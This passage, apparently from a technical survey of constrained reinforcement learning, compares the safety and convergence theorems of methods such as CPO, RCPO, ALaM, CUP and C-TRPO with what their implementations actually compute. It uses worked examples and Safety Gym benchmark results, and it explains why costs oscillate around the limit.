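The program includes a step that the analysis lacks. REP-PD-NN trains two cost critics and uses the lower of their estimates when it updates the policy. Taking the lower estimate is cautious for reward, but for cost it makes the agent more likely to underestimate danger. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, use the higher of two cost estimates for this reason.

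Even an exact implementation of REP-PD-TEG would have no useful guarantee in an experiment of this length. The paper scales returns to lie between 0 and 1. Ignoring constants and logarithms, and setting the remaining factors to 1, the average optimality gap after K rounds is at most

|A| d² / ((1 − γ)² √K),

where |A| is the number of actions. Each round takes about 1/(1 − γ) + 3 steps in the environment, or 103 at γ = 0.99, so a million steps give about 9,700 rounds. With two actions and d = 1, the bound is then about 200, although the gap can never exceed 1. It falls below 1 only after 400 million rounds, or about 41 billion steps.

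The researchers tested REP-PD-NN in Safety Gym, where a simulated robot has to reach a goal or push a box while avoiding hazards. They compared it with the same program without the learned representation. These are the average results of three runs of a million steps each:

| Task | Return without | Return with | Cost without | Cost with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PointGoal1 | −1.38 | −0.14 | 27.9 | 16.5 |
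| PointPush1 | −1.40 | −0.17 | 32.2 | 12.1 |
| PointPush2 | −1.40 | −0.03 | 13.0 | 10.9 |

The learned representation improved both measures on all three tasks, but the paper reports only "completed positive results", so there may be other tasks on which it did not help. The costs also varied widely between runs. On PointGoal1, the standard deviations were 19.0 without the representation and 12.7 with it, both larger than the difference between the averages. All the returns are negative. These tasks reward progress toward the goal, so a robot that never moved would have a return of about zero, higher than that of every policy in the table. Some of the reduction in cost may come from moving less. The comparison does not test the algorithm's bonus, three-step sampling or cap, because neither program includes them.

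A smaller experiment is closer to the algorithm the theorem covers. The agent manages a queue of up to nine jobs over ten steps, with two actions. The program keeps the exploration bonus but still fits the model with a limited number of gradient steps. The reward also depends on the time step, which the theorem does not allow unless the state includes the time. The program violated the constraint much less than a method that ignores it, but the researchers report only one run and draw no conclusion about the convergence rate. With ten states, ten time steps and two actions, a linear program with 200 variables gives the exact solution. On a problem this small, a reader could restore the exact lines of the algorithm one at a time and see which ones change the result.

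### Separated step sizes become fixed ones

*Reward Constrained Policy Optimization* by Tessler, Mankowitz and Mannor (2018), which introduced RCPO, uses separated step sizes in their classical form. The step sizes for the policy and the multiplier must each sum to infinity, while their squares sum to a finite number. The multiplier's step must also become negligible compared with the policy's. For example, if the policy's step at update k is k^(−0.6) and the multiplier's is 1/k, the ratio of the multiplier's step to the policy's falls from 1 at the first update to 0.025 at the 10,000th and 0.004 at the millionth.

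The theorem also assumes bounded returns, well-behaved noise and parameters that stay bounded. Every local minimum of the cost, as a function of the policy's parameters, must satisfy the limit. Under these conditions, the policy and the multiplier converge with probability one to a fixed point that is feasible and locally optimal. The assumption about local minima is the hardest to check for a neural network. It fails if the agent can settle into unsafe behaviour where every small change to the policy raises the cost. The multiplier then keeps rising without making the policy safer.

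RCPO also trains a critic on the penalized reward, which replaces the original constraint with a discounted cost. A second theorem covers this version if every policy that locally minimizes the discounted cost also satisfies the original constraint.

Many programs keep both step sizes fixed. Zhang and colleagues, for example, list learning rates of 0.0001 for the policy and 0.00001 for the multiplier, a constant ratio of 10 to 1, although they also update the multiplier less often. With a fixed step size, noise in the cost estimate keeps moving the multiplier even when it is already at the right value. If the estimate has a standard deviation of 10 and the multiplier's step size is 0.01, the noise typically moves the multiplier by 0.1 at each update.

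Some theorems allow a fixed step for the multiplier and state the resulting error. Chen, Onyejizu and colleagues (2024), in *Adaptive Primal-Dual Method for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, prove that the average return falls short of the optimum by at most the average error of the policy updates plus

ζ (B + (1 − γ)b)² / (2(1 − γ)²),

where ζ is the multiplier's step size and B bounds the cost per step. With B = 1, b = 10 and γ = 0.99, this term is 6,050ζ. A step size of 0.001 therefore permits a permanent shortfall of about 6, however long the training. Their guarantee for the constraint also covers the average cost over all iterations and not the final policy.

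The main idea of the method is to adapt the policy's learning rate to the multiplier m. In a preliminary test on a simulated car, a rate of 0.0006 worked better than 0.0003 when m was fixed at 1, but the opposite was true at m = 5. A larger multiplier makes the penalized objective change more steeply, so the same step can overshoot. The analysed algorithm uses either of two rates:

1 / (2(L_R + m L_C)) or μ / (2(L_R + m L_C)²).

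The constants L_R and L_C limit how quickly the gradients of return and cost can change with the parameters. The constant μ measures strong convexity, which means that the function being minimized curves upward at least as much as a parabola in every direction. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that this is generally false in reinforcement learning and suggest assuming it only near a local minimum. Strong convexity cannot hold everywhere if rewards and costs are bounded, because the penalized objective is then bounded for any fixed m, whereas a strongly convex function grows without limit away from its minimum.

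The practical version changes the learning rate and the multiplier update. Estimating the constants is resource-intensive, so the learning rate becomes H₁/(m + H₂) or H₁′/(m + H₂′)², with constants chosen by the user. The analysed algorithm updates the multiplier using only accumulated violations, while the practical version follows a PID rule that also uses the current violation and the latest change in cost.

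The first formula matches the analysed rate if H₁ = 1/(2L_C) and H₂ = L_R/L_C. The experiments use H₁ = 0.001 and H₂ = 3 on all four tasks, which corresponds to L_C = 500 and L_R = 1,500. The second formula uses H₂′ = 6 on the same tasks, which implies that L_R/L_C is 6 rather than 3. Both ratios could come from valid but loose upper bounds, but the researchers chose the H values as settings and did not measure L_C or L_R.

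In the experiments, the adaptive rates outperformed every constant rate on two tasks and matched the best constant rate on the other two. On one task, the researchers also multiplied all the rates by factors from 0.2 to 4. Across the eight settings, the standard deviation of the return was about 15 under the adaptive rules and 41 under constant rates. The adaptive rules did not make the agent safer, since the average cost exceeded the limit in four of the eight settings under the first rule, three under the second rule and three under the constant rates. The constant-rate programs used the same PID rule as the adaptive ones, so the comparison tests the adaptive learning rate, but none of the programs ran the complete analysed algorithm.

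### Gradient ascent on the multiplier becomes Adam

Gradient ascent on the multiplier, also called dual ascent, changes it by η(C(π) − b), where η is the learning rate, so the step is proportional to the violation. Many programs instead pass the gradient to Adam, a standard optimizer for neural networks. Adam divides a running average of the gradients by the square root of a running average of their squares, then multiplies the result by η. At the first update, both averages contain only the current gradient g, so the step is ηg/√(g²), which is η or −η. With η = 0.035, violations of 0.5 and 50 both raise the multiplier by 0.035, whereas gradient ascent would raise it by 0.0175 and 1.75 respectively.

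The training logs in *Vision–Language Signals in Constrained RL* (Tetteh and Fleming, 2026) show this effect. Tetteh and Fleming trained simulated drivers with PPO-Lagrangian, which combines a learned multiplier with proximal policy optimization (PPO), a common method for training neural policies. In two runs, the first-epoch cost exceeded the limit by 45.45 and 150.40, but the multiplier rose from 0.001 to 0.036 in both. Gradient ascent with the same η would have raised it to 1.59 and 5.27, respectively.

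Proofs for primal-dual methods rely on the multiplier's step being proportional to the violation. Each gradient ascent update raises the multiplier by at least η(C(π) − b), so the sum of violations over a run, with safe policies offsetting unsafe ones, is at most the multiplier's total rise divided by η. A bound on the multiplier therefore also bounds this sum. With Adam, the argument fails after the first epoch of the second run, where the rise divided by η is 1 and the violation is 150.

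Later steps depend on all earlier violations, so one large violation early in the run slows the multiplier's changes for a long time. If the first violation is 150 and all later ones are 5, the step at the 50th epoch is about 0.008 under Adam's usual settings, compared with 0.035 if the first violation had also been 5. The running average of gradients can also keep the multiplier moving in the wrong direction. If the cost is 50 above the limit for many epochs and then drops to 5 below it, the multiplier keeps rising for another 22 epochs.

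Tetteh and Fleming found that the multiplier changed by less than 0.046 per epoch in all their runs that used η = 0.035 and the vision signal described below. Over 50 epochs, it could therefore rise by at most 2.3, even if the problem required a much larger value. The multiplier is also hard to compare with the optimal one in a theorem, because their program standardizes the estimated effects of actions on reward and cost separately, dividing each by its standard deviation. A multiplier of 1 then gives equal weight to one standard deviation of each, and the equivalent multiplier in the original units can change at every update.

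The same study shows how to measure the effect of a single line of code with little computation. Tetteh and Fleming had added a danger score to the violation that drives the multiplier, and wanted to know whether the score gave advance warning of collisions. It came from CLIP, a model that rates how well an image matches a text. They replayed the multiplier updates from the recorded costs and scores, which reproduced the logged values to within 0.0000007. When they replayed the updates without the score, the multiplier changed by at most 0.00036 in any of 189 runs. The added term was never larger than 0.005, while the typical difference between cost and limit was about 15. The program also averaged the score over each epoch of 20,000 steps, which removed any information about the order of events within the epoch. Because this replay keeps the recorded costs fixed, it measures the direct effect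 on the multiplier but not later changes in the policy.

### One multiplier per state becomes a network

A state-wise constraint requires safety from every starting state, not just on average, so each state s needs its own multiplier m(s). Dual ascent would raise m(s) in proportion to that state's violation F(s) and leave the other multipliers unchanged. A program cannot store a separate multiplier for every state in a continuous space, so it trains a network that maps each state to its multiplier. The usual update changes the network's weights by gradient ascent on the Lagrangian. Zhang and colleagues point out that this update differs from dual ascent on the multipliers.

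The difference appears even with two states and a single weight w. If the states have features 1 and 0.8, their multipliers are w and 0.8w. Gradient ascent with step size 1 then adds F(s₁) + 0.8F(s₂) to w.

| Violations in s₁ and s₂ | Dual ascent changes the multipliers by | Gradient ascent on w changes them by |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 0 | +1 and 0 | +1 and +0.8 |
| 1 and −1 | +1 and −1 | +0.2 and +0.16 |

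In the first row, a violation in s₁ raises the multiplier in s₂, although s₂ has no violation. In the second row, s₂ is well within its safety limit, so its multiplier should fall, but it rises, and the multiplier in s₁ rises by only a fifth of the amount it should. In a neural network, the strength of such side effects also changes as the weights change.

Zhang and colleagues address this with an augmented Lagrangian multiplier network (ALaM). It adds a quadratic penalty on violations, with weight ρ, so the policy reacts to a violation before the multiplier has adjusted. It also calculates the value each multiplier should have after the update, max(0, m(s) + ρF(s)), and trains the network by least squares to match these targets.

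Least squares cannot prevent unwanted changes to the multipliers if the network is too simple to match the targets. With one weight, ρ = 1 and a violation of 1 in s₁ only, the best fit raises the multiplier by 0.61 in s₁ and 0.49 in s₂. If the states also have a second feature, with values 0 and 0.6, two weights can match both targets exactly. A single gradient step still changes the multipliers in the ratio 1 to 0.8, and only further steps toward the same targets remove the unwanted increase in s₂.

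The program that was run, SAC-ALaM, takes five small gradient steps at each update. Apart from the stop at zero, the first step of plain gradient descent on the squared error points in the same direction as the gradient ascent it replaces. The published formula computes the targets from the network's current weights. The later steps can reduce the side effects if the code keeps these targets fixed for all five steps, but if it recomputes them each time, every step repeats the original problem.

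The convergence theorem assumes that the network matches the targets exactly and that each policy update finds the exact optimum. It also assumes that the return is concave and the violation convex as functions of the policy, which is generally false. Earlier proofs avoid this assumption by working with occupancy measures, but Zhang and colleagues explain that having infinitely many constraints makes that approach difficult. Even under these assumptions, the theorem guarantees only weak convergence of the multipliers, meaning that their weighted averages over states converge while the multiplier of an individual state may keep fluctuating.

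The constraint also differs. In the program, F(s) is the expected discounted cost from state s, and the theorem requires F(s) ≤ 0. Since costs are never negative, no policy can make F(s) less than 0, so the Slater condition fails and the multipliers can never decrease. The experiments relax the constraint to F(s) ≤ 0.1, which allows the multipliers to decrease but weakens the safety guarantee. At γ = 0.99 and a cost of 1 per unsafe step, a policy that is certain to enter an unsafe state once still meets the relaxed constraint if this happens at least 230 steps later.

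Zhang and colleagues tested SAC-ALaM on eight simulated robot tasks, with five runs of four million steps each. It achieved the best overall balance of return and cost among the compared methods, and its training curves fluctuated less than those of an ordinary multiplier network. The most informative comparison kept the quadratic penalty and replaced only the least-squares update with gradient ascent. This made the training curves fluctuate more and the results worse, which is evidence that the least-squares update helps in practice, even though the program meets few of the theorem's assumptions.

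### Exact policy evaluation becomes a learned critic

Some methods use the expected cost to decide which policies are allowed, so an error in the cost estimate can make an unsafe policy look acceptable. Chow, Nachum and colleagues (2018) provide a clear example in *A Lyapunov-based Approach to Safe Reinforcement Learning*. Their method starts from a feasible policy, the baseline, and spreads the unused part of its cost budget over time. They describe it for episodes that end, but the discounted version works in the same way. If the baseline has expected cost C₀, the allowance per step is

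ε = (1 − γ)(b − C₀).

With a limit of 10, a baseline cost of 6 and γ = 0.9, the allowance is 0.4. Let L(s) be the baseline's expected discounted cost from state s, plus ε/(1 − γ). At the starting state s₀, L equals the limit b. A new policy is allowed if, in every state,

E[c(s, a) + γL(s′)] ≤ L(s).

L serves as a Lyapunov function, which control theorists use to prove a property of a whole trajectory by checking one step at a time. Applying the inequality at each step in turn shows that the new policy's total expected cost is at most L(s₀) = b.

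Safe policy iteration computes L exactly, finds the best allowed action probabilities in each state and uses the result as the next baseline. Every policy it produces is feasible, and the return never falls. However, the algorithm may stop before it reaches the best feasible policy. Once a policy uses the whole budget, the allowance is zero, and the next policy cannot offset a higher cost in one state with a lower cost in another.

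The deep versions learn the costs with neural networks. The program solves the constrained choice of action at sampled states, and one version then trains a policy network to imitate the solutions. Both the critic and the imitation introduce errors. If they cause the new policy to break the one-step inequality by up to δ in each state, the same argument gives

C(π) ≤ b + δ/(1 − γ).

With a limit of 10, an error of 0.4 per step allows a cost of 14 at γ = 0.9 and 50 at γ = 0.99. The guarantee also depends on the previous policy being feasible, so an error can carry over to later updates. If the critic estimates that the current policy exceeds the limit, the allowance becomes negative and there may be no allowed policy. The program then needs a recovery rule that the theorem does not cover. The user can check for such errors by comparing the critic's prediction at the starting state with the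 average cost of new episodes.

### Replacements and their symptoms

The symptoms below can also have other causes, so they indicate where to look first.

| Replacement | Assumption lost | Visible symptom |
|---|---|---|
| Exact or full-batch step becomes a mini-batch step | Each update finds the best fit to all the data | Results change with the batch size or the number of gradient steps per update |
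| Separated, shrinking step sizes become fixed | The policy stays close to its best response, and noise averages out | The multiplier keeps moving late in training, and moves less with a smaller step size |
| Gradient ascent on the multiplier becomes Adam | The multiplier's step is proportional to the violation | The first step equals the learning rate, whatever the size of the violation |
| One multiplier per state becomes a network | Each multiplier depends only on violations in its own state | Multipliers rise in safe states that resemble dangerous ones |
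| Exact policy evaluation becomes a learned critic | The safety check uses the true expected cost | The critic predicts a cost within the limit, but new episodes exceed it |

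## Constrained policy optimization: a guarantee for every update and what approximation does to it

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) bounds how far the cost can exceed its limit after any single update, whereas the theorems discussed so far concern a whole run. This bound would be useful for an agent that learns on real equipment, but it does not show that training reaches the best feasible policy. The theorem allows policies of any form, including neural networks. It assumes that every update solves an optimization problem exactly, but in practice constrained policy optimization (CPO) solves an approximation of that problem from sampled data.

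### How much the cost can change in one update

The bound compares the current policy π with a new policy π′. It uses the cost advantage A(s, a), which is the change in expected cost if the agent takes action a once in state s and then follows π, compared with following π throughout. The exact difference in cost between the policies is

C(π′) − C(π) = E[A(s, a)] / (1 − γ),

where the states come from the discounted share of time that π′ spends in each state, and the actions come from π′. The agent has not yet run π′, so it does not know which states π′ visits. CPO uses the states of the current policy instead. The resulting estimate has the right value and slope at π, but it gets worse as the two policies move apart.

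Achiam and colleagues first bound the difference in the share of time the two policies spend in each state. The total variation distance between the policies in a state is half the summed absolute difference between their action probabilities. Summed over all states, the absolute difference in the share of time is at most 2γ/(1 − γ) times the average of this distance. The error in E[A] is at most this sum times ε, the largest absolute value, over all states, of the expected advantage of the new policy's actions. The exact formula divides E[A] by 1 − γ, so the resulting error is at most 2γε/(1 − γ)² times the average distance.

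A trust region keeps the distance small. It requires the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, another measure of the difference between action probabilities, to be at most δ. The total variation distance never exceeds √(KL/2). CPO looks for the policy with the highest estimated return inside the trust region whose estimated cost is at most b. Any policy that meets these two conditions satisfies

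C(π′) ≤ b + √(2δ) γε / (1 − γ)².

The same expression, with ε computed from the reward advantages, limits how far the return can fall in one update.

### What the bound permits

With δ = 0.01, γ = 0.99 and ε = 1, the permitted excess is 0.141 × 0.99 / 0.0001, or about 1,400. If the cost is at most 1 per step, the discounted total cannot exceed 100, so every policy satisfies the bound. Achiam and colleagues used the same δ with γ = 0.995 in their experiments, which gives an excess of about 5,600 for ε = 1. Their cost limits ranged from 0.1 to 10. Reducing the excess to 1 at γ = 0.99 would require a δ of about 5 × 10⁻⁹, two million times smaller, because the excess shrinks only with the square root of δ.

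A smaller ε also tightens the bound, and ε shrinks as the new policy approaches the current one. But for the bound to limit the excess to 1, ε would have to be about 0.0007. Nobody can measure ε in a large task, because it is a maximum over all states, including those the agent never visits.

The actual error can be far below the bound and still matter. Suppose an agent can open a door at the first step and then walk off a ledge behind it, after which it incurs a cost of 1 at every step. Every other choice leads to a safe state where the agent stays. The current policy opens the door with probability 0.1 and, once behind it, walks off the ledge with probability 0.1, so at γ = 0.99 its expected cost is about 1. The new policy raises both probabilities to 0.3. Its true expected cost is about 8.8, but CPO's estimate is 4.9 because it adds the separate effects of the two changes and leaves out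 their interaction.

With a limit of 5, CPO would treat the new policy as safe. The trust region does not exclude it either, because the average KL divergence is only 0.0017. The divergence is 0.15 at the door and at the ledge, but these states account for only about 1 percent of the discounted time. In this example ε is about 20, and the theorem's bound on the excess is about 28,000, while the true excess is 3.8.

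Achiam and colleagues also derive an update that guarantees a feasible policy each time. It adds the error bound to the estimated cost and requires the sum to stay within the limit. With ε = 1 and γ = 0.99, a policy whose cost is 5 below the limit could change by a KL divergence of only about 10⁻⁷, assuming the estimated cost stays the same. They expected such steps to be too small in practice, so CPO uses a trust region of fixed size without guaranteeing that every policy is feasible.

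### What the program computes

Each update in the 2017 experiments starts with 50,000 or 100,000 steps of data from the current policy. The algorithm uses these data and learned critics to estimate the current cost and the advantages. It then approximates the estimated return and cost with linear functions of the policy's parameters, and the KL divergence with a quadratic function. With one constraint, this simplified problem has a closed-form solution.

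The solution requires multiplying a gradient by the inverse of H, the matrix of second derivatives of the KL divergence. Since H is too large to invert, the program approximates the product with the conjugate gradient method, which only requires multiplying vectors by H repeatedly. A line search then shortens the proposed step until the sample estimates of cost and KL divergence are within their limits.

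A step within the trust region can reduce the linearized cost by at most √(2δ gᵀH⁻¹g), where g is the gradient of the cost. If the current cost exceeds the limit by more than this, no step in the trust region can bring the linearized cost down to the limit, so the algorithm takes a recovery step chosen only to lower the cost.

| Part of the program | Relation to the cost bound |
|---|---|
| Linear return and cost, quadratic trust region | Harmless if the line search confirms both conditions |
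| Conjugate gradient | Harmless on the same condition |
| Line search on sampled data | Sufficient only if the sample estimates are exact |
| Advantages from learned critics | Outside the theorem |
| Recovery step | Outside the theorem, because the estimated cost may stay above the limit |

The first two rows are less serious than they look, because the proof of the cost bound doesn't require the new policy to be the best one available, only to meet the two conditions that the line search checks. The bound on the return also requires that the estimated return not fall, which the line search in the published pseudocode doesn't check. For safety, the main gap is therefore between sample estimates and true values.

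The choice of advantage estimator affected safety. Achiam and colleagues used generalized advantage estimation (GAE), which adds up the critic's one-step prediction errors and gives later errors less weight. A parameter λ controls how quickly the weight falls. For the larger robots, using λ = 1 for the cost advantages led to overestimates of the size of the cost gradient and to unsafe steps, so they set λ to 0.5.

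"Constrained Policy Optimization" (2017) also adds a safety margin that is not part of the theorem. A separate network predicts the probability of entering an unsafe state within the next few steps, and the program adds this probability to the cost. For most tasks, the paper compares methods on this increased cost. CPO kept it close to the limit, while a primal-dual method with the same kind of policy update sometimes exceeded the limit, for example when a four-legged robot learned to run. In a separate test without the margin, CPO still nearly satisfied the original constraint.

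### The 2019 comparison with Lagrangian methods

Ray, Achiam and Amodei (2019), in *Benchmarking Safe Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, tested CPO on the 18 constrained tasks of Safety Gym. Three simulated robots, Point, Car and Doggo, each had to reach goals, press buttons or push a box, at two levels of difficulty. Every step with an unsafe contact had a cost of 1, and the limit was 25 per episode of 1,000 steps. They compared CPO with PPO and trust region policy optimization (TRPO), the unconstrained method that CPO extends, and ran both with and without a learned Lagrange multiplier. Training took 10 million steps for Point and Car and 100 million for Doggo, with three runs per task.

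The researchers divided each result by unconstrained PPO's result on the same task, then averaged the ratios over all 18 tasks. The cost rate is the average cost per step over all of training.

| Method | Final return | Final violation | Cost rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| TRPO | 1.09 | 1.13 | 1.00 |
| CPO | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.65 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.25 |
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 0.33 | 0.02 | 0.27 |

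CPO removed about 40 percent of PPO's violation, while the Lagrangian methods removed at least 97 percent. Their returns were much lower, partly because the constraint rules out the highest-reward behaviour. On the four-legged Doggo, their normalized returns were 0.00 and 0.05, so they met the limit without learning the task. CPO reached 0.55 there, but its violation was slightly larger than unconstrained PPO's.

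Ray and colleagues attribute CPO's violations to approximation errors and infer that Safety Gym is harder than the tasks of 2017. They also note that the Lagrangian methods kept to the limit more or less reliably despite their own approximation errors, which contradicts the earlier result. Achiam co-wrote both papers. The explanation is plausible, but the study did not measure the errors or remove them one at a time. It also left out the learned safety margin, and the researchers tuned each method by hand.

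Sampling noise alone could be considerable. For Point and Car, each update used 30,000 steps, or 30 episodes. If the cost per episode has a standard deviation of 30, the average over 30 episodes has a standard error of 5.5, more than a fifth of the limit.

CPO did worse than methods that use equally noisy data, so noise does not explain the difference. A likely reason is how each method responds to a persistent error. Suppose the cost limit is 25 and the estimated cost of every new policy is 3 too low. CPO computes its multiplier from scratch at each update and accepts a policy with an estimated cost of 25 and a true cost of 28. At the next update, it measures the excess and aims for 25 again, but the same error takes it back to 28. A learned multiplier keeps rising while the measured cost is above 25, so the excess cannot persist indefinitely if a higher multiplier still lowers the cost.

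OpenAI's *Safety Gym* page calls the finding surprising and says it overturned a previous result. Achiam writes in his doctoral thesis, *Exploration and Safety in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), that the benchmark revealed the limits of CPO and led him to work on multiplier methods instead. *Fault Identification Enhancement with Reinforcement Learning (FIERL)* (2024) still cites the 2017 paper for the claim that CPO generally enforces constraints better than primal-dual optimization.

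### Whether later comparisons agree

*Constrained Update Projection Approach to Safe Policy Optimization* (Yang, Ji and colleagues, 2022) tested CPO, both Lagrangian methods and its own method, CUP, on five simulated robots. CUP is in the last column. The costs are averages over ten runs and the last 500 iterations.

| Task | Limit | CPO | TRPO-Lagrangian | PPO-Lagrangian | CUP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
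| Ant | 103 | 120.8 | 131.1 | 112.5 | 99.1 |
| Hopper | 83 | 76.6 | 40.4 | 83.3 | 80.0 |
| Swimmer | 24.5 | 42.1 | 49.6 | 54.9 | 23.3 |
| Humanoid | 20 | 26.1 | 18.2 | 22.9 | 19.9 |
| Humanoid-Circle | 50 | 43.6 | 53.8 | 41.2 | 48.2 |

CPO and TRPO-Lagrangian each exceeded the limit on three tasks, and PPO-Lagrangian exceeded it on four, although by only 0.3 on Hopper. These results confirm that CPO often ends above the limit, but not that Lagrangian methods are reliably safer.

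The results of a later benchmark are closer to the 2019 result. *Embedding Safety into RL* (Milosevic, Müller and Scherf, 2024) compared ten methods on four navigation and four locomotion tasks, with five runs of 10 million steps each. Averaged over the tasks, CPO's final cost was above the limit and TRPO-Lagrangian's was below it. However, TRPO-Lagrangian accumulated notably more violation during training than the other methods that finished below the limit, because its cost oscillated around it.

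### CUP: a bound for the estimator used in practice

CPO's theorem uses exact advantages, but its program estimates them with GAE. Yang and colleagues extend the bound to GAE and recover CPO's result at λ = 0. Their method first looks for a policy with a higher estimated return, then projects it onto the closest policy that meets the estimated cost constraint. *Projection-Based Constrained Policy Optimization* (2020) had already used this two-step scheme.

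The extension does not make the bound informative. For the same ε and the same average distance between policies, the error term is

(1 − λ)(1 + γλ(N − 1))

times CPO's, where N is the number of states. With γ = 0.99 and the common setting λ = 0.95, this factor is 0.05 for a single state, passes 1 at 22 states and reaches 47 at 1,000 states. The robots in the experiments have continuous states, for which the expression is infinite. An earlier paper on the method, *CUP* (2022), described its bounds as tighter than CPO's, of order γ/(1 − γ) instead of γ/(1 − γ)², but that comparison leaves out the number of states.

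The safety theorem for the complete update also appears to lack a condition. The projection adds a penalty on policy change to the estimated cost, and the theorem's bound on excess cost is proportional to the penalty's weight, which implies that a weight of zero guarantees a feasible policy. But with λ = 0 and no penalty, the constraint is CPO's, and the ledge policy satisfies it with an estimated cost of 4.9 despite a true cost of 8.8.

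Yang and colleagues' implementation of CUP avoids CPO's linear and quadratic approximations by training the network directly with gradient steps. The projection is only approximate, and it uses a multiplier that the program carries over between updates and raises whenever the measured cost exceeds the limit. This makes the implementation similar to a Lagrangian method, and the learned multiplier may explain some of CUP's success. CUP stayed within all five limits in the table above but finished above the limit in the benchmark of Milosevic and colleagues.

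### C-TRPO: a trust region that ends at the cost limit

Milosevic and colleagues' constrained TRPO (C-TRPO) changes the shape of the trust region by adding a barrier term with weight β to the KL divergence. In the exact version, this term goes to infinity as the new policy's cost approaches the limit, so a trust region of any finite size contains only safe policies. If the first policy is safe and every update is exact, all later policies are safe too.

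No program can carry out this update, because it requires the true cost of policies the agent has not run. C-TRPO uses CPO's estimate instead, which brings back the same kind of error. Its worst-case bound has the same form as CPO's, except that δ is reduced by the share of the trust region that the barrier uses. If the barrier uses half, the excess of 1,400 in the earlier example falls only to about 990.

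The barrier can still prevent a bad step that CPO would accept. The experiments use β = 1 and a barrier based on x log x, where x is the margin below the limit and costs are discounted averages per step. In the ledge example, the barrier term for the new policy is 0.036, which exceeds δ = 0.01, so C-TRPO rejects the step. If both probabilities rise equally, C-TRPO lets them rise from 0.1 to at most about 0.22, where the true cost is 4.85, just under the limit of 5.

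This protection weakens near the limit. The program's barrier term reverses the roles of the old and new policies, and with x log x it stays finite up to the limit. At δ = 0.01, one update can use about 41 percent of a margin of 0.1 and all of a margin of 0.01. A logarithmic barrier would never allow an update to use more than about 13.5 percent of the margin, but Milosevic and colleagues chose x log x because it performed better in their experiments.

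They also prove a convergence result, which CPO lacks. If the update steps become infinitely small, the policy follows a continuous path that never leaves the safe set and ends at an optimal safe policy. The proof assumes exact gradients and a parametrization that can represent every policy and change it in any direction. Tabular softmax policies qualify, but a neural network of fixed size generally does not when there are very many states. The result does not cover finite steps or sampled data, and they leave a regret analysis for finite samples to future work.

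The implementation of C-TRPO computes its update much as TRPO does, with a linear objective, a quadratic trust region and a line search. *CSPO* (2026) describes the method the same way. If sampling errors take the policy over the limit, C-TRPO lowers the cost to below 80 percent of the limit before it resumes maximizing reward. On the eight tasks, it finished within the limit with a competitive return, and it accumulated less violation during training than the other high-return methods. Tests without the new trust-region geometry or the 80 percent rule indicated that both reduce violations, so the geometry accounts for only part of the reduction.

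Other researchers have applied CPO's estimates in other settings. *ACPO* (2023) proves worst-case bounds on return and cost when both are measured as long-run averages per step. CPO's own bound is useless there because it grows without limit as γ approaches 1. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026), like CPO, estimates the return and cost of a new policy from the states of the current one. These estimates are exact in value and slope only at the current policy, so the error that CPO's theorem bounds remains.

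## Why training oscillates around the constraint, and multiplier rules that damp it

A learned Lagrange multiplier can correct an error that CPO repeats at every update, but it also tends to make the cost oscillate around the limit. These oscillations occur even in a problem with two scalar variables and exact gradients, so noise and neural networks are not the only causes.

### Gradient steps that circle the solution

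Suppose one player chooses x to minimize the product xy, and another chooses y to maximize it. The only saddle point is x = y = 0. If both take gradient steps of size h at the same time, the new values are

x′ = x − hy and y′ = y + hx.

Squaring and adding these makes the cross terms cancel, which leaves

x′² + y′² = (1 + h²)(x² + y²).

The point (x, y) therefore moves away from the solution at every step. With h = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1 percent per step, and after 1,000 steps the distance is about 145 times its starting value. Each step is perpendicular to the line from the point to the solution, so the point circles the solution once every 63 steps.

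Smaller steps slow the outward spiral but don't stop it. With h = 0.01, the distance grows by about 3 percent per revolution instead of 37 percent. Slowing only one player doesn't stop it either, because if x has step size p and y has step size q, the quantity qx² + py² grows by a factor of 1 + pq at each step. If the players alternate updates, each using the other's latest value, the point stays on a closed curve around the solution.

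As in the earlier argument about gradient ascent on the multiplier, the average of x over K steps is (y_K − y₀)/(hK). If y is bounded, this average shrinks as 1/K, so average-iterate theorems can hold while the individual policies keep swinging. Moskovitz and colleagues use the same problem and describe its averages as convergent, but this requires bounded values or shrinking steps. With h fixed at 0.1, no bounds, and a start at x = 1 and y = 0, the average of x over the first 1,000 steps is about −1.1, farther from the solution than x was at the start.

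### The same motion in the two-state problem

The two-state CMDP from the first section has the same structure. Its Lagrangian can be written as

(m − 1)(v − 1/2) − 1/2,

which is xy minus a constant, with x = v − 1/2 and y = m − 1. The only differences are that v must lie between 0 and 1 and m cannot be negative. With gradient steps of 0.1 from v = 0.6 and m = 1, the swings grow until v first reaches 0 after about 340 updates.

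A policy that fully adapts to each multiplier jumps from one extreme to the other as soon as m passes 1. The table shows this for a multiplier that starts at 0.5 and changes by 0.4(v − 1/2) at each update.

| Update | Multiplier m | Best response v | Average of v so far |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.5 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 0.7 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.9 | 1 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 5 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.80 |
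| 6 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.67 |
| 7 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.71 |
| 8 | 1.1 | 0 | 0.63 |

After 100 updates the average is 0.51, and after 1,000 it is 0.501. The policy itself never gets closer to 1/2. A smaller step size keeps the multiplier closer to 1, for example between 0.99 and 1.01, but the best response still switches between always and never collecting the reward.

Moskovitz and colleagues observed this behaviour in a simulated walker with a limit on its height. In a single training run, the agent swung between walking normally and lying on the ground. The average over several runs looked stable because runs that swing at different times partly cancel out, so readers need to see the individual runs to rule out oscillation.

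### Why averaging the network's parameters does not help

The average policy is nearly optimal, but a network that uses the average of the stored networks' weights may not reproduce it, because a network's output is not a linear function of its weights. Moskovitz and colleagues call this kind of averaging ineffective for deep networks.

A policy with a single parameter θ shows the problem. Suppose the agent takes the rewarded action with probability 1/(1 + e^(−θ)) in both states of the example. It almost always collects the reward at θ = 10, and collects it about 2 percent of the time at θ = −4. An equal mixture of these two policies collects reward on 51 percent of steps, close to the limit of 50 percent. Averaging their parameters instead gives θ = 3, and that policy collects reward on 95 percent of steps, far above the limit.

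Hidden units cause a further problem. Take a network with input s and output

a₁ max(0, w₁s) + a₂ max(0, w₂s).

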